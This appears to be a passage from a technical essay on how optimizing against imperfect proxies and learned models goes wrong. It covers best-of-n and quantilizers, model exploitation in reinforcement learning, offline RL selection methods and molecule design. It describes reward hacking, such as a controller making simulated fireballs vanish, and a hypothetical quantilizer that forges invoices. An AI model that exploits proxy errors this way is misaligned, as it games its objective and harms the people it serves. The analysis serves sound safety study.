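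Kwa and colleagues also separate how often a policy exploits the proxy from how extreme each exploit is. They argue that under a fixed KL limit, a policy trained to raise its proxy reward can do so by making its exploits more extreme, which lowers the quality of its other responses. Counting exploits alone could therefore miss much of the change.

### Coverage and pessimism

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on what selection can achieve with an inaccurate proxy. Let s be the proxy's root-mean-square error over outputs drawn from the base policy. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the average squared error among its choices is at most ns², and the average error is at most s√n. For a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of outputs, the same argument gives a limit of s/√q. If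 s is 0.05, the proxy could be wrong by up to 0.5 on average at n = 100.

Their guarantee for best-of-n includes this growing term and another that shrinks as n rises. The shrinking term depends on coverage, which measures how well the base policy represents the better policy one hopes to match. It is how many times likelier the better policy is than the base policy to produce a given output, averaged over the better policy's outputs. A low number means good coverage. If the better policy is a quantilizer that ranks outputs by true reward, the number is 1/q.

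Even with the best choice of n, the loss from best-of-n can be of order s^(2/3), whereas the theoretical optimum is of order s when coverage is good. If s is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n comes close to the optimum if no output is far more likely under the better policy than under the base policy.

Huang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that does reach the optimum, up to a constant factor. It approximates the policy that maximizes average proxy reward minus β times a chi-squared penalty for departing from the base. That policy multiplies each base probability by

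max{0, (U(a) − λ)/β},

where λ makes the results sum to one. The algorithm draws N outputs, uses them to estimate λ, and then accepts or rejects a second batch one at a time with probabilities proportional to these weights. Drawing more outputs improves the approximation without making the selection stronger, because β sets the strength separately. Choosing the best β requires knowing s and the coverage, or tuning.

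With a chi-squared penalty, an action's weight grows linearly with its score, while with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For example, suppose errors make up 0.1% of the imitator's actions and score 1, while everything else scores 0. With the chi-squared penalty, errors make up 1.1% of the selected actions at β = 0.1 and 10% at β = 0.01. With the KL penalty, they make up 96% at β = 0.1. The same β doesn't represent the same selection strength under both penalties, but the chi-squared penalty leaves much more room for misjudging β.

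In tests of the small language model Phi-3-Mini on grade-school math problems, the results depended on the reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across all the tasks tested were not statistically significant.

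The theory takes the base policy as given and covers only proxy error. Imitator errors still affect s, because s averages over the imitator's own outputs. If 0.1% of those outputs are errors that the proxy overrates by 1, s is at least 0.03, and removing them would lower s even if the proxy stayed the same. But the chi-squared penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the human, so it is too small for actions whose probability the imitator overestimates. It therefore doesn't replace a penalty for the imitator's own uncertainty.

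### A robot with a faulty simulator

Best-of-n is also used in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a network used camera images and instructions to propose up to 75 short movement plans at each step of a simulated task. A second simulator predicted each plan's safety and progress, and the robot carried out the best-scoring plan. The experiment varied proxy error by deliberately adding errors to the second simulator, such as random shifts in where it placed objects, while keeping the base network fixed.

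Selection helped a little on average. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, going from 1 plan to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the same change brought violations down to 4.5%. But on some tasks, more plans made things worse. In one group of tasks near simulated people, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 plans to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect, so they aren't typical.

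Another of their tests comes closer to measuring contamination. They replayed saved decisions under a rule that rejected every plan the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. Any unsafe plan it still chose had passed this filter because the simulator wrongly predicted it to be safe. The number of such choices rose from 95 with 5 plans to 161 with 75, so a fifteenfold increase in n raised the count by only about 70%.

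### Changing the base instead of the proxy

Gao and colleagues also briefly compared starting models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both trained on the same kind of human demonstrations. The larger model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both models. If the larger model was the better imitator, this suggests that imitator error played little part in the decline of the gold scores. The evidence is weak because they compared only two sizes and didn't measure how well either model imitated people.

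Carey tested quantilizers at strengths from q = 0.5 to q = 0.01, with a fixed proxy for each task. At each strength, a different imitator learned only from the demonstrations that selection had kept. At q = 0.01, these were about 38 of 3,835 recorded attempts in the hopping task, 9 of 901 in the car task and 4 of 380 in pinball. Proxy scores rose as q fell in the hopping and car tasks but showed no clear trend in pinball. An imitator trained on so few examples may do badly for reasons unrelated to the proxy, so we can't separate the effect of stronger selection from that of scarcer data in these results.

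Stroebl and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about the base. They kept the tests fixed and changed the model that wrote the programs. Programs that passed were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. This pattern held across several families of models and was stronger on problems with poor tests. For some weak models, even a program that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Those models could never match GPT-4o through more attempts, because repeated sampling doesn't change how often a passing program is wrong on a given problem.

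This matches the mixture model's prediction that, with the same proxy, a base with more high-scoring errors gives worse selections. However, Stroebl and colleagues counted incorrect programs, which people also write. Testing the formula for imitators would require planting a known share of actions that no demonstrator takes, keeping the proxy fixed, and counting how many planted actions are selected at each value of q.

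## Model exploitation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Trials on a real robot are slow and expensive, so researchers often fit a model of the environment and train the policy inside it. The policy may then score well through model exploitation, which means using the model's errors to collect reward that the policy would not get in the real environment.

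The learned model in these systems usually predicts how the environment responds to an action, whereas an imitator predicts which action a demonstrator would take. Some methods for learning from fixed datasets train an imitator and pick its highest-value samples, so they are more similar to a quantilizer.

### Training a policy inside a learned model

Model-based reinforcement learning repeats a loop:

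1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record each state, each action and the state that followed.
2. Fit a dynamics model to the records, so that it predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Improve the policy using simulated experience from the model.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

Write η(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns in the real environment and η̂(π) for what it earns in the model. Step 3 maximizes

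η̂(π) = η(π) + (η̂(π) − η(π)).

A policy can raise its total predicted reward by performing better or by reaching states where the model errs in the policy's favor. As with the optimizer's curse, the highest estimate is probably due partly to error.

The usual checks against overfitting don't prevent model exploitation, as Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) explain in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. A developer can test the dynamics model on held-out records, but those come from the same policies as the training data. The test therefore measures accuracy where data is plentiful, while optimization steers the policy toward states where data is scarce. When Kurutach and colleagues used a single model to train a simulated swimming robot, the predicted reward rose during each round of policy optimization while the real reward fell.

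ME-TRPO trains several networks on the same records, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. At each simulated step, it picks one network at random to predict the next state, so the policy can't rely on a mistake that only one network makes. Optimization continues as long as the policy improves in at least 70% of the networks. Performance rose as the number of networks increased from one to 5, 10 and 20, especially for robots with more complex dynamics. Averaging the networks' predictions worked less well than picking one at random, and on one task the policy still overfitted. Policies trained with the full method performed about as well as those trained without a model, using roughly a hundredth of the real experience.

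### A game without fireballs

A well-known example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. In the game, a Doom scenario, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters chose the moves. They trained the controller with an evolutionary method, which tries many parameter settings and generates new ones near those that scored best.

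In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some episodes. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Nothing like this is possible in the real game. The controller also had access to the prediction network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

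Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploits harder to find by raising the network's temperature setting, which makes its predictions more random. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
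| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful for the real one. The result at temperature 0.10 isn't a clean example of exploitation, because the simulated monsters never fire at that setting, whatever the controller does. Every policy gets an inflated score, so no search is needed to find the error. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence, because they depended on particular movements that training had selected.

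At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard to be useful for training. A developer therefore has to find the best temperature by testing in the real game, which isn't always possible.

### Why short simulations help

Errors in a dynamics model compound because each prediction starts from the one before. If every simulated step has a 1% chance of a serious error, 14% of 15-step simulations contain at least one, compared with 87% of 200-step simulations and over 99% of 500-step simulations. A longer simulation also gives the policy more chances to reach a state where the model's errors favor the policy.

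Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed a method called MBPO that starts many short simulations, or rollouts, from states that the agent really visited. A bound on the real reward shows what the length k trades off. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, let ε_m be the model's error per step under the new policy, and let γ be the discount factor, slightly below 1, by which rewards lose weight with each step of delay. Their bound simplifies to

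η(π) ≥ η_k(π) − (2r_max/(1 − γ)) · (γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m),

where η_k(π) is the reward predicted with k-step rollouts and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. One more step lowers the first error term by γ^k ε_π and raises the second by ε_m. Longer rollouts therefore improve the guarantee only while γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps.

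Under worst-case assumptions about how the model's error grows as the policy changes, the best rollout length is always zero, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues instead measured this growth and found that it was slower for models trained on more data, which can justify short rollouts.

In MBPO's experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. The model's predicted rewards for a trained policy were highly correlated with the real ones, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate reward. MBPO also uses an ensemble of networks, so rollout length may not fully explain these results.

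### When a perfect model makes things worse

With short rollouts, the policy needs some other estimate of what happens after the simulation ends. Most methods use a value function Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate toward

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. The estimate for one state thus depends on the estimate for the next.

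This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset. Offline methods such as MOPO and MOReL add a penalty where the learned dynamics model is uncertain, on the theory that the model's errors cause training to fail. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this theory by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics, which removed all uncertainty and reduced the penalties to zero. The theory predicts that performance should then improve, but it did not.

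It collapsed on most tasks. In the scores below, 0 is roughly random behavior and 100 is roughly expert behavior. MOBILE was among the best existing methods, and RAVL is a method that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
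| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Sims and colleagues attribute the collapse to what they call edge-of-reach states. If rollouts last k steps and always start from recorded states, the policy may reach some states only at step k. Training uses the estimated values of these states to update the values of the states before them, but never updates the edge-of-reach values themselves, because no simulation continues from there. If one of these values is too high, nothing corrects it. The policy moves toward that state, and the error spreads backward through the other estimates.

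They checked this in a simple two-dimensional environment with known dynamics, using rollouts of 10 steps instead of full episodes of 30. The estimated values grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Correcting the values of edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states encountered in training, solved the problem completely. They also calculated that, on one of the standard tasks, model errors could explain the exploding estimates only if the model predicted rewards of around 100 million per step, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10.

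RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, which gives lower values to states where they disagree. Sims and colleagues argue that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because the dynamics model's uncertainty tends to be high in the same states.

Their result changes the explanation for methods that combine short rollouts with a learned value function and a fixed dataset. It doesn't explain the disappearing fireballs, since Ha and Schmidhuber simulated whole episodes and scored them by survival time, without a value function. Sims and colleagues also say that dynamics errors remain a separate problem, and that the learned models for these benchmarks happen to be very accurate. A quantilizer can also fail by exploiting its scoring function even when the model it searches is perfect, so a failure under selection doesn't by itself show that the model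 was inaccurate.

### Choosing among an imitator's samples

Other offline methods train a value function directly on the recorded transitions, without a dynamics model, but this function is unreliable for actions that the dataset doesn't contain. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. In one of their experiments, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same data, but only one acted in the environment and generated that data. The other did much worse in every trial. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried the action and recorded the disappointing result, whereas the other agent had no way to test its overestimates.

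Their method, BCQ, restricts the choice to actions like those in the data. It trains an imitator of whatever policy collected the data, draws n candidate actions from it, adjusts each one slightly, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. A separate network learns the adjustments, which are limited to ±Φ, by following the gradient of the value function. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is plain imitation. As n and Φ grow, it approaches an unrestricted search for the action with the highest estimated value.

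BCQ was the only method tested that matched or outperformed the data-collecting policy on all of Fujimoto and colleagues' tasks. Plain imitation did best when the data came from an expert. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), however, found that when a single policy had produced all the data, the offline methods then available did not outperform that policy.

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed BCQ's adjustments, which leaves best-of-n with a learned base and a learned proxy. The algorithm works as follows:

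1. Train an imitator on the recorded states and actions by maximum likelihood, then freeze it. Theirs splits each dimension of an action, such as the force at one joint, into 40 intervals and predicts the dimensions one after another.
2. Start with eight untrained value functions.
3. Take a batch of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward r and a next state.
4. For each next state, draw N actions from the imitator. Score each by the lowest of the eight value estimates, and keep the highest score.
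5. Multiply that score by γ, add r, and move all eight estimates for the recorded state and action toward the result. Repeat from step 3.
6. To act after training, draw N actions from the imitator and take the one with the highest score.

Suppose that r is 2, γ is 0.99 and three candidates score 40, 55 and 47. The target in step 5 is 2 + 0.99 × 55, or 56.45. If a fourth candidate never occurs in the data and the value functions wrongly score it at 90, the target becomes 91.1.

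The imitator's errors can therefore corrupt the proxy as well as the choice of action. Suppose errors make up 0.1% of the imitator's samples and the value functions always score them 10 points above the best ordinary candidate. With N = 5, a set of candidates includes an error 0.5% of the time, which inflates the best score by 0.05 points on average. With N = 400, it includes one 33% of the time, and the average inflation is 3.3 points. Because each target builds on estimates that are already inflated, the inflation accumulates to γ/(1 − γ) times these amounts. With γ = 0.99, that is 99 times, or about 5 points for N = 5 and 327 points for N = 400. A quantilizer with a fixed proxy doesn't have this problem, since its imitator isn't used to train the proxy.

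### More samples and better imitators

If the value estimates are exact, a larger N provably never makes EMaQ's policy worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that in practice a very large N raises the chance of drawing an action unlike those in the data, and the estimated value of such an action may be wrong.

They tested seven values of N from 5 to 400 on simulated robots. On some datasets performance rose with N, as the theory predicts, and on others it was erratic. On the medium-expert datasets, which combine data from a half-trained agent and a fully trained one, small values of N worked well and performance tended to fall as N grew.

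Ghasemipour and colleagues found other explanations for much of this rise and fall, although it resembles what imitator errors could cause. For HalfCheetah, a large N slowed learning so much that performance was still improving when training ended. For Hopper, training on larger batches largely removed the decline. For the walking robot, performance rose and then collapsed during training, but it did the same under BCQ and most settings of another offline method, so a large N wasn't the only cause.

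Their comparison of imitators is more informative. They replaced their usual imitator with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which earlier methods including BCQ had used. A VAE is a network that generates actions from random codes. When each imitator acted on its own samples, the two performed almost identically. When EMaQ selected from their samples, the version with the VAE did much worse, and its performance never rose steadily with N.

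Evaluating the imitators alone would therefore not have revealed a difference that mattered a great deal under selection. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that the VAE produced more actions unlike the data. It may also have failed to produce some good actions, leaving fewer to select from, and either explanation would fit the scores.

On a second group of tasks, they compared imitation with EMaQ at whichever N gave the best result.

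| Task | Imitation | EMaQ | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, partial demonstrations | 46.2 | 74.6 | 8 |
| Kitchen robot, mixed demonstrations | 52.5 | 70.8 | 8 |
| Kitchen robot, complete demonstrations | 27.2 | 36.9 | 64 |
| Ant robot, small maze | 59.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Ant robot, small maze, diverse data | 58.8 | 94.0 | 50 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 24.5 | 27.9 | 128 |

Choosing the best N after seeing the results somewhat inflates EMaQ's scores, but several of the gains are large. They often needed little selection. With N = 5, EMaQ turned an imitator of random behavior that scored nothing on HalfCheetah into a policy that scored about 2,000 points. In larger mazes, EMaQ had no success at any value of N.

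Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, tried a better imitator, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an action remains. Their method, SfBC, draws M candidate actions from this model and picks one with probability proportional to e^(αQ), so it approximates a KL-regularized policy with β = 1/α.

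Chen and colleagues illustrate one source of imitator error with a car that starts between two goals. Full throttle in either direction is the best action, and the data contains equal numbers of trips each way. An imitator limited to a single bell curve has to center it between the two directions, where the car barely moves. SfBC reached a goal in time on every trial and BCQ on 88%. Implicit Q-learning, which fits a bell curve, succeeded on 15.7%. When all the trips to one side were removed from the data, all three methods succeeded every time.

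On nine walking and running datasets, SfBC averaged 75.6 and BCQ 51.9. On six ant-maze datasets, the averages were about 74 and 24. SfBC also trains its value function differently, which Chen and colleagues found important in the larger mazes, so these gaps can't be attributed to the imitator alone. In a separate test, they changed only the imitator, and diffusion clearly beat a VAE and a bell curve in most experiments. The advantage was greatest on datasets that mix several policies, such as medium-expert. An imitator trained on such a mix can easily give probability to actions between those of the different policies, which none of them would take.

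### Diffusion and flow policies since 2023

Later methods still use an imitator to propose actions and a value function to select them. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model as the imitator and trains the value function only on actions in the dataset. Unlike in EMaQ, the imitator's errors therefore can't inflate the value estimates during training, though they can still affect which action the system finally takes.

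Many recent methods use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a realistic action along a smooth path. For purely offline learning, *Value Flows* (2025) trains a flow imitator, draws N actions from it and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. It describes this as an implicit KL constraint that keeps the selected policy close to the imitator. However, the imitator may differ from the policy that collected the data. *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its own flow imitator matches the data-collecting policy only up to finite-sample and optimization errors.

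Other methods train the policy itself to produce high-value actions. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) builds on a framework that maximizes estimated value while penalizing departures from recorded behavior. *Q-Flow* (2026) uses a guidance coefficient to balance staying close to the dataset against exploiting the value function.

The form of the penalty matters. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common choice, which rewards the policy for giving recorded actions a high log-likelihood. This is the objective that trains imitators, and it barely penalizes a little misplaced probability. Suppose a policy that matches the data moves a share δ of its probability to an action that no record contains, and that the value function rates this action D points above the policy's average. The expected value rises by δD, and the likelihood term, with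 weight α, falls by −α log(1 − δ). The best share is

δ = 1 − α/D

whenever D is greater than α. If D is twice α, half of the policy's actions will be ones that never appear in the data. Under best-of-N, by contrast, an action's share can't exceed N times its probability under the imitator.

### How the two problems compare

| | Model-based reinforcement learning | Offline selection from an imitator | Quantilizer with an imitator |
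|---|---|---|---|
| What the model learns | How the environment responds to actions | How the data-collecting policy acts | How people act |
| What the system optimizes | Reward predicted by the model | A value function learned from the same data | A proxy utility, up to the top fraction q |
| How it searches | It repeatedly improves a policy, with or without gradients | It draws N samples; some methods also follow gradients | It samples from a fixed base |
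| Whether acting corrects the model | Yes, if the loop continues | No, the data is fixed | No, unless people review the actions |

An error in a dynamics model can directly raise a policy's score. In the learned Doom game, for example, the agent survived longer when the model made a fireball vanish. An imitator's error does little damage unless a separate proxy also scores the action too highly, so the fireball example is closer to proxy error than to imitator error. Offline selection involves both errors, and they tend to occur together. Where the dataset contains few similar actions, the imitator has to extrapolate what the data-collecting policy would do, and the value function has to extrapolate how well the action would turn out.

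New data can correct a dynamics model because it shows what actions do in the environment. A policy that exploits an error takes actions where the model is wrong, and the next round of training includes the results. Kurutach and colleagues found that stopping optimization according to real performance was too cautious, because the policy then explored too little to train a good model. When EMaQ could collect new data, Ghasemipour and colleagues reversed their caution. They flattened the imitator's distribution so that it proposed unusual actions more often, and they gave a bonus to actions on which the value functions disagreed.

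A quantilizer's actions don't provide this correction. If it sends forged invoices, developers may learn that the invoices harm the school, which is evidence about the proxy, but they don't learn how often volunteers would send them. They can learn that only from more observations of people or from a person's judgment of the action. Retraining could make the error worse if developers mixed the system's actions into the demonstrations. If the quantilizer that forged invoices half the time at q = 1% supplied a tenth of the next training set, an imitator that matched the data would give the invoices a probability of about 5%, up from 0.5%. The invoices would then fill the next quantilizer's whole top 1%, so it would always send them.

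Exploitation doesn't require gradients. Ha and Schmidhuber's evolutionary method only tried parameter settings and compared their scores, yet it still arrived at the trick with the fireballs. Each generation of settings started from the most successful of the last, so the search could move far from the random play in the data. A quantilizer or EMaQ instead samples from the same imitator at every decision. This limits how much more likely any single action can become than it was under the imitator, but the limit multiplies with each successive decision.

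## Protein and molecule design with learned generative models

Chemists and biologists use learned models to search for new molecules and proteins, and these searches can fail in the same two ways as a quantilizer. In offline design, a generative model learns from known examples which molecules or protein sequences are realistic, a predictor scores candidates for a desired property, and a search looks for high-scoring candidates without running new experiments. The generative model is the imitator, and the predictor's score is the proxy utility. The demonstrator is evolution for natural proteins and past chemists for drug-like molecules.

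Designers need some model of what is realistic because there are so many possibilities. Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, note that chemists have synthesized only about 10^8 substances, while there are perhaps 10^23 to 10^60 potential drug-like molecules. Designers can make the candidates that a search selects and count how many work, which gives direct evidence of how often selection fails.

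### Conditioning by adaptive sampling

A predictor trained on a few thousand proteins can be badly wrong about sequences unlike them. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, proposed a method, CbAS, that keeps the search close to known sequences. Write m(x) for the generative model's probability of a sequence x, which they call the prior, and T for the event that the property reaches a target, such as a certain brightness for a fluorescent protein. The predictor gives P(T|x), the probability that x reaches the target. CbAS aims to sample from

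m(x)P(T|x)/P(T),

which is the prior conditioned on success. If the predictor's scores carried no uncertainty, P(T|x) would be 1 for sequences above the target and 0 for the rest, and this distribution would be exactly a quantilizer with q = P(T).

Sampling from the prior and keeping the successes rarely works, because designers usually want something the prior would almost never produce. CbAS approaches the target in stages:

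1. Fit the prior m to known sequences, and start a search model s as a copy of it.
2. Draw a batch of sequences from s and score them with the predictor.
3. Set a temporary target near the top of the batch's predicted values, and never lower it from one round to the next.
4. Weight each sequence by m(x)/s(x) times its predicted probability of reaching the temporary target.
5. Refit s to the weighted batch and return to step 2.

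The ratio m(x)/s(x) provides the protection. If the search model produces a sequence 1,000 times as often as the prior, the ratio divides that sequence's weight by 1,000. Without the ratio, each refit could spread a little probability onto sequences unlike any in the data. The predictor would overrate some of them, and the next refit would spread probability further out from those.

A few months earlier, Brookes and Listgarten had presented a similar method without a prior in *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018). They argued that rival methods explored too little because of their priors. The 2019 paper recommends the earlier method only when the predictor is certain to be unbiased.

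To compare methods on sequences that nobody had made, Brookes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to real measurements of protein fluorescence and treated its output as the true brightness. They then trained predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data, and a VAE on the same sequences to serve as the prior. CbAS found brighter proteins than the seven other methods they tested. The three methods that used no prior ended up with sequences that the predictor scored highly but whose true brightness was low. The predictor's errors caused these failures, and the prior limited the effect of such errors.

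### If the prior is wrong

CbAS has no protection against errors in the prior, because step 4 weights each sequence in proportion to its prior probability, m(x). If the prior makes a non-folding sequence 1,000 times too likely, step 4 gives that sequence 1,000 times the weight it should have.

The contamination formula gives the share of errors in the distribution that CbAS tries to sample from, if the chance of reaching the target replaces the chance of being in the top set. Suppose that 0.1% of the prior's sequences can't fold, and that the predictor gives these an average 5% chance of reaching the target, compared with one in 10,000 for sequences that can fold. A third of the distribution then consists of sequences that can't fold. With a harder target, the chances might fall to 1% and one in a million, and the share would rise to 91%. A more accurate search doesn't help, since it only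 brings the samples closer to this distribution.

Brookes and colleagues acknowledge that a prior could mislead a search. They cite evidence that image models can assign high likelihood to images unlike their training data, but report no such problem in their own work. They might have missed it because their simulated ground truth assigned a brightness to every sequence, including any that wouldn't fold in a real cell.

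The prior mainly serves to mark where the predictor is likely to be accurate, which is why both were trained on the same data. The drawback is that, as in offline reinforcement learning, both models have to extrapolate to the same unfamiliar cases, so where the prior is wrong, the predictor can easily be wrong too.

### Dead areas and methane

Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues designed molecules with three linked networks. An encoder turns a molecule, written in a text notation called SMILES, into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into text. A predictor estimates the molecule's properties from that list. A designer can then search the space of all such lists, called the latent space, for points with high predicted scores and decode them into new molecules.

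The latent space can contain what Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues call "dead areas", which decode to text that doesn't describe a possible molecule. To reduce this problem, they used a VAE, which adds noise to each molecule's latent point during training so that the decoder has to handle a wider range of points. In a model trained on 250,000 drug-like molecules, 26% of random latent points still failed to produce a valid molecule in 1,000 attempts.

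Chemistry software can discard invalid text with almost no computation. But the decoder also sometimes produced formally valid molecules that are unstable in practice, such as cyclobutadiene. The decoder proposed these molecules and the objective didn't penalize them, so both contributed to the problem.

Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, tested whether a search moves into dead areas, where points rarely decode to valid molecules. They took training points, training points with increasing amounts of noise, and points chosen by a search, and decoded each point 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell with distance from the training data and was lowest for the points chosen by the search.

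The decoder produced too much methane at points far from the data. Methane is the single letter C in SMILES. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato suggest this happens because C is by far the most common character, so a C followed by a stop can be a likely output. The empty translations that exact search found in translation models may have a similar cause.

The decoder's errors made the text invalid, but the predictor and the search rule selected the points where it made them. The search used expected improvement, the average amount by which a point would beat the best value so far, counting shortfalls as zero. If a point's predicted value equals the best so far and has a normal error with standard deviation σ, its expected improvement is about 0.4σ, so doubling the uncertainty doubles the expected improvement. Favoring uncertain points is sensible when the next step is an informative experiment,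 but in latent space it can select points that the decoder never learned to handle.

Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a point would decode properly, and multiplied the expected improvement by that probability. The share of chosen points that produced drug-like molecules rose from less than 5% to more than 80%, though a molecule only had to be valid and more than about five characters long to count as drug-like. The number of distinct new molecules rose much less, possibly because many points decoded to the same molecule.

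On one measure of drug-likeness, the new molecules' average score rose from the 11th percentile of the training data to the 79th. Another objective placed no limit on the reward for dissolving in oil rather than water, although Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato note that a drug's preference for oil should fall within a certain range. The classifier corrected the generative model's fault but not this flaw in the proxy objective.

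### Predictors that disagree at the top

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) examines both generative models and predictors. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the work, the researchers built a deliberately useless generator that copies a training molecule and inserts one carbon atom at random. It scored 0.982 out of 1 for matching the chemical properties of real molecules, the same as a VAE, and got a perfect score for novelty. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to select from a generator's outputs.

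Renz and colleagues split the data for each of three drug targets in half and trained three predictors of whether a molecule is active. The first two learned from the same half with different random seeds, and the third learned from the other half. The search maximized the first predictor's score. As the search went on, that score rose well above the other two, which sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the first predictor and its training data.

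In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduced this result and found a simpler explanation. They set some molecules aside before training and scored them with all three predictors. For one target, the first predictor gave its top-ranked molecules scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but the predictor trained on the other half of the data scored them below 0.2. This gap appeared without any search, as expected from the winner's curse. Each dataset had between 40 and 140 active molecules, so predictors could perform equally well overall and still disagree about the best candidates.

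Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the predictors agreed about held-out molecules. On these tasks, the same search methods no longer produced a large gap. But the team also started these searches from molecules in the same dataset instead of a general collection, so the better predictors may not fully explain the smaller gap.

The predictors thus caused the gap between the scores, but another failure remained. Even when the predictors agreed, a text-generating network produced molecules that chemists would reject, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulfur-sulfur bonds. The network had drifted away from ordinary chemistry as it repeatedly retrained on its own best outputs, and the predictors' agreement couldn't reveal this because they all scored only activity.

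### Enzymes from neural networks

Johnson, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Computational scoring and experimental evaluation of enzymes generated by neural networks*, made more than 500 natural and generated enzymes from two families and tested them for activity. In the first round, only two of the 72 sequences generated by two neural networks were active. They had chosen these sequences to have varied scores instead of high ones.

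Much of the fault lay in the training data, so even a perfect imitator of that data would have produced broken enzymes. Johnson and colleagues had trimmed the natural sequences to remove parts that might interfere with production in bacteria. For one family, the trimming often removed the region where two copies of the enzyme join, which the enzyme needs to work. None of the natural sequences they tested from that family worked either. When they trimmed two well-studied enzymes in the same way, both lost their activity.

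They retrained the networks on full-length sequences and improved how one of them generated new sequences. In the final round, they selected candidates as follows:

1. Discard sequences with obvious defects, such as long repeats.
2. Keep those that ESM-1v, a protein language model, scores above a strict threshold based on natural sequences.
3. Pick 200 of these at random for each network and enzyme family, and predict their structures.
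4. Rank the 200 with ProteinMPNN, a network that estimates how well a sequence suits a structure.
5. Test 18 chosen at random from the top 40.

The last two steps amount to a quantilizer with q = 0.2, applied to sequences that have already passed a filter.

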